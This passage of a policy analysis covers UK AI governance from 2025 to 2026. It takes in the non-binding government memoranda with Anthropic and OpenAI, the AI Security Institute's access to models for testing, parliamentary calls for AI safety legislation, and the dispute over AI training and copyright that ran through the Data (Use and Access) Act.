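Kyle signed the first of the company agreements with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 13 February 2025, the day before he announced AISI's new name. The agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), opens with a statement of shared belief in AI's potential. The two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, with the government giving priority to privacy and public trust. They would also "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI.

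The last section lists subjects they intended to explore: scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups and universities, and the use of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models at work. The section ends by stating that the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and does not affect any binding agreements or future procurement.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed on 21 July 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is broader and, if anything, vaguer. After an introduction on sovereign AI, it states that the parties are to "collaborate to identify opportunities" for using advanced models in government and business, which could include justice, defence and security, and education technology. On infrastructure, OpenAI would help DSIT look for ways to deliver the Action Plan's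 priorities. This "may include exploring" a role for the company in AI Growth Zones.

The section on security commits both sides to work together to understand and reduce risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information. The closing disclaimer is the same as the one in Anthropic's agreement.

Neither company promised in the memoranda to give AISI a model before release or to invest a specific sum, and the government did not commit to buying anything. AISI's access to models depended on separate arrangements, which the memoranda did not change. The memoranda were therefore almost useless as a substitute for the bill, though Kyle did not present them as one.

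The agreements did have some practical effect. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. The company describes the project as building on the memorandum. Even a non-binding agreement can give a supplier months of contact with the officials who will be buying, and the procurement clause does not remove that advantage.

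DSIT also signed memoranda with the chip designer Nvidia and with Cohere in June 2025, and announced a partnership with Google in July. DESIblitz (2025), which describes the Google agreement as one with Google DeepMind, reports that critics called it "dangerously naive". They thought it could make public services too reliant on private technology firms and make those firms harder to regulate.

### Was Kyle too close to the companies?

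Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised a similar concern about the OpenAI memorandum, that regulators who come to depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favour it when they make policy. Critics also pointed to how often Kyle met technology companies. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving everyone in Britain access to the paid version of ChatGPT, at a cost of up to £2 billion. Its sources said Kyle had never taken the idea very seriously, and it did not go ahead.

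The defence of the agreements is that a technology secretary has to deal with the companies that make the technology. Kyle had told MPs, in an answer about social media algorithms, that ministers needed to apply to technology companies the kind of "statecraft" they had previously reserved for their counterparts in government. AISI's work and the investment the government wanted both depended on good relations with developers. The memoranda were also not exclusive, as Engadget noted, so signing with OpenAI did not stop DSIT from using Anthropic's models.

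Kyle's frequent meetings with the companies are weak evidence that they captured him. It is more awkward for him that he told Parliament voluntary commitments were no longer enough, then within eight months signed new voluntary agreements with two of the leading developers as the promised law became less likely. There is no proof that the companies asked him to drop it. But he gave up the government's main source of leverage over them while also asking them for data centres and software.

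The question came up again in 2026, when Anthropic appointed Clifford, the author of the Action Plan, to a global lobbying role. He intended to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds AI research with public money. Onwurah told Narayan that this was "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information. Clifford advised the government well before the appointment, so the job is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan, but it makes it harder for ministers to argue that managing declared interests is enough protection.

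### The model AISI did not see

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), crediting the *Financial Times*, reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only American vetting organisations had examined the model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time, so voluntary testing still worked for companies that chose to take part.

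It is not clear how much choice Anthropic had. In June, the US government had blocked foreigners from using the company's earlier models. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to certain American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that the US government alone would end up reviewing frontier AI.

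Those fears soon looked reasonable. AISI lost its early access for 17 days after the White House prompted the suspension by asking to examine the models first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Asked on 12 October whether the restored access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

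Kyle's bill might not have helped in this episode, though the episode is often cited as an argument for it. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. If British law required a company to share a model and the US government asked the company to withhold it, the company would probably do what the US government asked. A law would have been more useful in ordinary cases, because under the voluntary system a company can stop cooperating when it is in a hurry or dislikes the results.

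### The calls for a law in 2026

Several groups called for AI legislation that autumn, but they wanted different laws. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, was about harms that people already suffer, such as sexualised deepfakes and biased profiling of prisoners. The committee found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that developers can far too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body with strong powers, covering the whole supply chain. Kyle's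 bill would have met hardly any of these demands.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to ask about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", whereas two years earlier Kyle had named the two things a bill would do.

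Byrne's committee began taking evidence on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs then put that testimony to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. Taylor (2026) observed in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute was in a delicate position because it needed to stay on good terms with the developers while calls to regulate them grew.

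The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but pointed out that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that any action would follow when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

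The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Kyle's bill would have closed one of them, the lack of statutory power to gain access to models, and gone some way towards the independent checking of companies' safety claims. It would have done nothing, as he described it, about several others:

- controls on how companies train models and use them internally
- mandatory reporting of incidents
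- a power to restrict or halt deployment
- legal liability for harm
- protection for whistleblowers

The committee also wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It acknowledged that most of the firms building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. This is the main difficulty with its programme, because a power to halt deployment would let Britain keep a dangerous model off its own market but not stop anyone from training one abroad.

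On 29 November, AISI's directors warned Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a Commons committee the next day (transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

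Burnham set out four principles. People must be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how well developers manage those risks. Governments should try to get the greatest benefit from AI, which includes keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them. He said some people in the leading companies had told him that intervention was needed.

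If the principles on incidents and independent checks became law, they would go further than Kyle's bill. Burnham offered them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" that would continue during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An international approach suits a problem that Britain cannot solve alone, but international agreements are slow. AISI's access to the next model still depends on the company that makes it and, increasingly, on the White House.

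## What was the copyright dispute about, and what did Parliament settle?

In its response to the Action Plan, DSIT left open whether AI companies should be able to copy books, songs, pictures and journalism to train their models without first asking the owners. In spring 2025 this copyright dispute held up a largely unrelated data bill in the House of Lords, and Kyle then proposed to deal with it in the wider AI bill, which never appeared.

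### When copying needs permission

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in Britain needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Copyright covers the way an author expresses something but not the facts or ideas, so a journalist may read a rival's article and report the same facts in different words. AI developers say their models learn in a similar way. But a developer has to copy the article to train a model on it, and that copy needs a licence even if the finished model contains no trace of it.

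The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two copyright exceptions that developers have cited. One covers temporary copies, such as those a web browser makes to display a page. It fits training poorly because the copies must be transient or incidental and have no economic significance of their own. The other dates from 2014 and covers text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large numbers of works), but only for non-commercial research. Researchers must already have lawful access to the works, for example through a subscription, and must acknowledge the source where practicable.

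A university team can therefore mine the journals its library pays for, but a company cannot use this exception to train a product it intends to sell. It is less clear whether the exception applies when a university trains a model for research and a company later commercialises it. RELX, which publishes journals, asked the government to issue guidance saying that this would require licences.

British copyright law also applies only to copying done in Britain. Large developers told the government that they train their general-purpose models elsewhere, usually in the United States, where they argue that the "fair use" doctrine allows it. American courts have not yet settled the question, and more than 70 copyright cases have been reported. So although British law was stricter than most, it did not cover much of the training that British creators were complaining about.

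### The government's preferred option

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Clifford's plan came out partway through and recommended making the British rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the European Union's. In the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ministers offered four options:

- leave the law as it was
- strengthen copyright, so that developers would need a licence in every case, even for models they trained abroad and offered in Britain
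- allow data mining for any purpose, with few or no restrictions
- allow data mining for any purpose unless the owner had opted out, and make developers disclose more about their training material

Ministers preferred the last of these, which resembled EU law. A developer could copy any work to which it had lawful access, including anything on the open web, unless the owner had reserved the rights in a form that software could read. In that case, the developer would need a licence. A news publisher, for instance, could reserve everything it published and sell access. Disclosure would help owners check whether developers had respected their reservations.

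The government said it would not introduce the exception, its preferred policy, without disclosure rules and an easy way to opt out. But the technology for opting out was not ready. The government acknowledged that the existing tools had significant technical limitations and that developers had not adopted them consistently.

### A photographer's opt-out

Suppose a photographer wants to keep her pictures out of AI training. She uses a robots.txt file on her website to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away. Under the proposal, a developer that ignored the file and copied her pictures for training in Britain would infringe her copyright. But the file works for a site, not for individual pictures, and the government acknowledged that owners cannot use it to allow crawling for a search engine while refusing it for generative AI.

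The government conceded that an artist's reservation of rights would protect only the copies to which she had applied it. It would not cover a picture that a magazine had published under licence, or one that an admirer had posted on a blog without asking, if those sites had not reserved any rights. The government thought it "may be desirable" for a reservation to cover other copies too, so that developers would have to make an effort to avoid them all. But it proposed no rule and asked respondents what developers should do.

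According to the blog, many copyright owners argued that the exception could not cover pirated copies because nobody has lawful access to them, but a crawler cannot reliably tell a pirated picture from a licensed one.

The photographer could also embed a reservation in each image file, or list her pictures in a register of works that are off limits for training. But developers did not consistently recognise embedded reservations, and no law required them to consult a register. Under existing law she needs to do none of this, because a company must get permission before copying any of her pictures in Britain for commercial training. Neither that rule nor an opt-out would help her much if the company trained its model in California.

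### The arguments over the opt-out

The developers' best argument was that strict British rules did not keep British works out of AI models, because a company can train its model in a country with looser rules and then offer it in Britain. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said that if this continued, "the only difference will be the UK will not see the economic upside". Small firms suffer most because they are less able to train abroad. Many adapt an existing model to a particular task, such as legal research, and are likely to do the copying in Britain.

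Several large developers disliked the opt-out too. They wanted the unrestricted exception because they expected so many owners to opt out that little useful material would be left. OpenAI objected that it would have to check for newly reserved works before every training run.

The evidence that looser copyright rules would bring AI training to Britain is weak. Companies also choose a location for its energy costs and computing resources, and the government eventually concluded that an opt-out exception might not decide where they train. The argument about small firms is stronger, though a narrower exception could help some of them.

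Creators and publishers thought an opt-out reversed the basic principle of copyright. UK Music, which represents the music industry, said consent "must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance said opting out would be a significant burden for individuals, and impossible for those with many works. Owners would also find it hard to sell licences to companies that could copy most works for free, and the resulting models might compete with them.

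Creators added that licensing already worked under existing law. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed material to AI companies or were discussing it. This is good evidence that a market exists, but it does not show that the market supports creators. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small.

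Developers expected owners to opt out in large numbers, while creators expected many to find opting out too difficult. Both could have been right about different owners. A large news group would probably have reserved all its rights and sold licences, while many illustrators would have left their work unprotected because they lacked the time or knowledge to do the same. The exception would then have given developers free use of work by the owners least able to opt out.

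### Kidron's amendments

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make a more limited change. She wanted developers to disclose what they had copied, without changing the rules on copying. Owners cannot enforce their rights if they do not know who has used their work. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), she said that preventing the creative industries from identifying those who took their work was "not neutral".

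Peers had added an earlier version of her proposal to the bill, but the government removed it in a Commons committee in March 2025. According to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*, a Liberal Democrat MP tried to restore it in May and lost by 287 votes to 88. On 12 May, peers then voted 272 to 125 for a new version, whose text is in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

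The amendment would have required ministers to write regulations within 12 months of the Act for any AI service with a significant number of British users. The companies behind these services would have had to publish information about their training data, give copyright owners a way to identify every work of theirs that the companies had used, and name their crawlers and explain what each was for. Because the duty depended on where a service had users, it would have covered models trained abroad. It would not have made that training unlawful, but owners could have used the information to negotiate licences or sue in other countries.

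The Commons rejected this version, citing "financial privilege", the principle that MPs have the final say over public money. Peers do not normally insist on an amendment after such a rejection, but they may propose a different one. Kidron's next version asked for "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which works developers had used and how they had obtained them. It made enforcement optional and gave ministers until six months after a planned government report to produce the regulations. Peers passed it on 19 May by 289 to 118, according to UK Parliament's record of the vote, and 18 Labour peers voted for it, up from 7.

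Kyle asked MPs to reject this version on 22 May, by which time he had become more conciliatory. Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) reports that he opened by saying how much he cherished Britain's creative sector, a point he admitted he "should perhaps have said a bit more about". Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright* reports that Chris Bryant, the creative industries minister, had already said the government would not go ahead without a technical way for people to reserve their rights. This was a smaller concession than it sounded, because the consultation had set much the same condition.

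MPs rejected the amendment, again on the formal ground that it would involve charges on public funds. On 2 June peers voted by 242 to 116 for a third version, which would have required only a ministerial statement on copyright infringement and a draft bill on disclosure. MPs rejected that too the next day, by 317 to 185 according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025). Their reason this time was that the statement was unnecessary, rather than its cost.

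Ministers mainly argued that they should not legislate piecemeal while still considering the consultation responses. This was a reasonable argument for delaying the details. A duty to let owners identify every work would have been onerous for a developer that trains on billions of items, and Parliament had not settled what duty would be proportionate. But ministers had called transparency a "prerequisite" of their preferred option, and most of the other respondents wanted it too. Ministers could have accepted a general duty to disclose without deciding whether developers needed permission to copy.

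Peers insisted on the third version on 4 June, by 221 to 116. If neither House gave way, the whole bill could fall. Jim Knight, a Labour peer, had said in May that the consultation "preferred the wrong option" and that the creative sector no longer trusted the government. He had never voted with the government on this issue, but now did so because, he said, Parliament was "perilously close to losing" the bill. In his speech, recorded by Parallel Parliament, he said Britain needed the bill to keep personal data flowing from the EU and to give coroners access to social media companies' data. After a last debate on 11 June, the Lords let the bill pass without a disclosure duty.

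### What the Act required

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law later that month and put duties on ministers but none on AI companies. Part 7 gave ministers nine months to publish a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. They had to consider the four options from the consultation and any alternatives they thought appropriate. They also had to make proposals on disclosure, licensing, technical tools, developers' access to data, and enforcement, and take account of AI systems developed abroad.

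Ministers also had to publish a statement of progress within six months and an assessment of the options' economic effects within nine. These provisions did not require them to change the law. Parliament set deadlines for the government to report, but did not decide whether companies may train AI on protected works without permission or must disclose which works they use.

### What 11,520 responses can show

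The government received 11,520 responses to the consultation. Of these, 81% preferred stronger copyright and 10% wanted to leave the law as it was, so about nine in ten opposed any loosening. The opt-out was supported by 3%, and the unrestricted exception by even fewer. Many of those who chose stronger copyright were content with the existing rules on copying and mainly wanted disclosure so that they could enforce them.

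These percentages do not measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part, most of them represented the creative industries, and many copied or adapted campaigners' template answers. A count of responses also gives a self-employed illustrator the same weight as a trade body representing hundreds of companies. The consultation does show that the creative sector was almost united and well organised. Several of the developers the opt-out was supposed to attract also opposed it, which is more telling because a compromise needs some support from both sides.

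### Policy in 2026

The government published its progress statement on 15 December 2025, and the report and economic assessment on 18 March 2026, just inside the deadline. By then Kendall was running DSIT. In the report, ministers confirmed that the opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but did not choose a replacement. They also decided against the unrestricted exception, and against applying British copyright law to models trained abroad, because companies might withdraw those models from Britain.

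Ministers said they would not reform copyright until they were confident that the changes would work. They discussed, but did not commit to, a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research, that would not let anyone generate work competing with the originals. The economic assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), could only illustrate the likely costs and benefits. Caution was sensible given such limited evidence. However, it left the status quo in place 15 months after ministers had written, in December 2024, that it "cannot continue".

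Ministers promised further work on four subjects. techUK's *A reset not a retreat on AI copyright* lists a summer consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance, and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report due in the autumn. The other two were a review of the tools creators can use to control their work online, and help for independent artists. techUK doubted whether they would find it any easier to reach agreement on these subjects.

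The abolition of DSIT in July 2026 made it unclear who was in charge. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked in her October letter *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026) which minister was now responsible. She also asked when the consultation on replicas would begin, which had not opened that summer as planned. In August, the new business department had answered Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition on disclosure. It said it was still considering whether the government should have a role, including the statutory duty the petition requested, which was roughly what Kidron had wanted more than a year earlier.

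Performers had no new protection either. On 30 November, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors asked Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, for a right to object to unauthorised AI replicas of themselves. In their letter, quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), they wrote that "there are no protections in place". This overstates the problem, since the government's March report found that existing law gives some protection but does not cover every case.

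The courts have clarified the law a little more. In November 2025 the High Court ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a picture library, against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion was not one because there was no evidence that it contained any of Getty's pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that Getty had dropped many of its most interesting claims at the trial, and in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Pinsent Masons expects the appeal to leave parts of the law unsettled.
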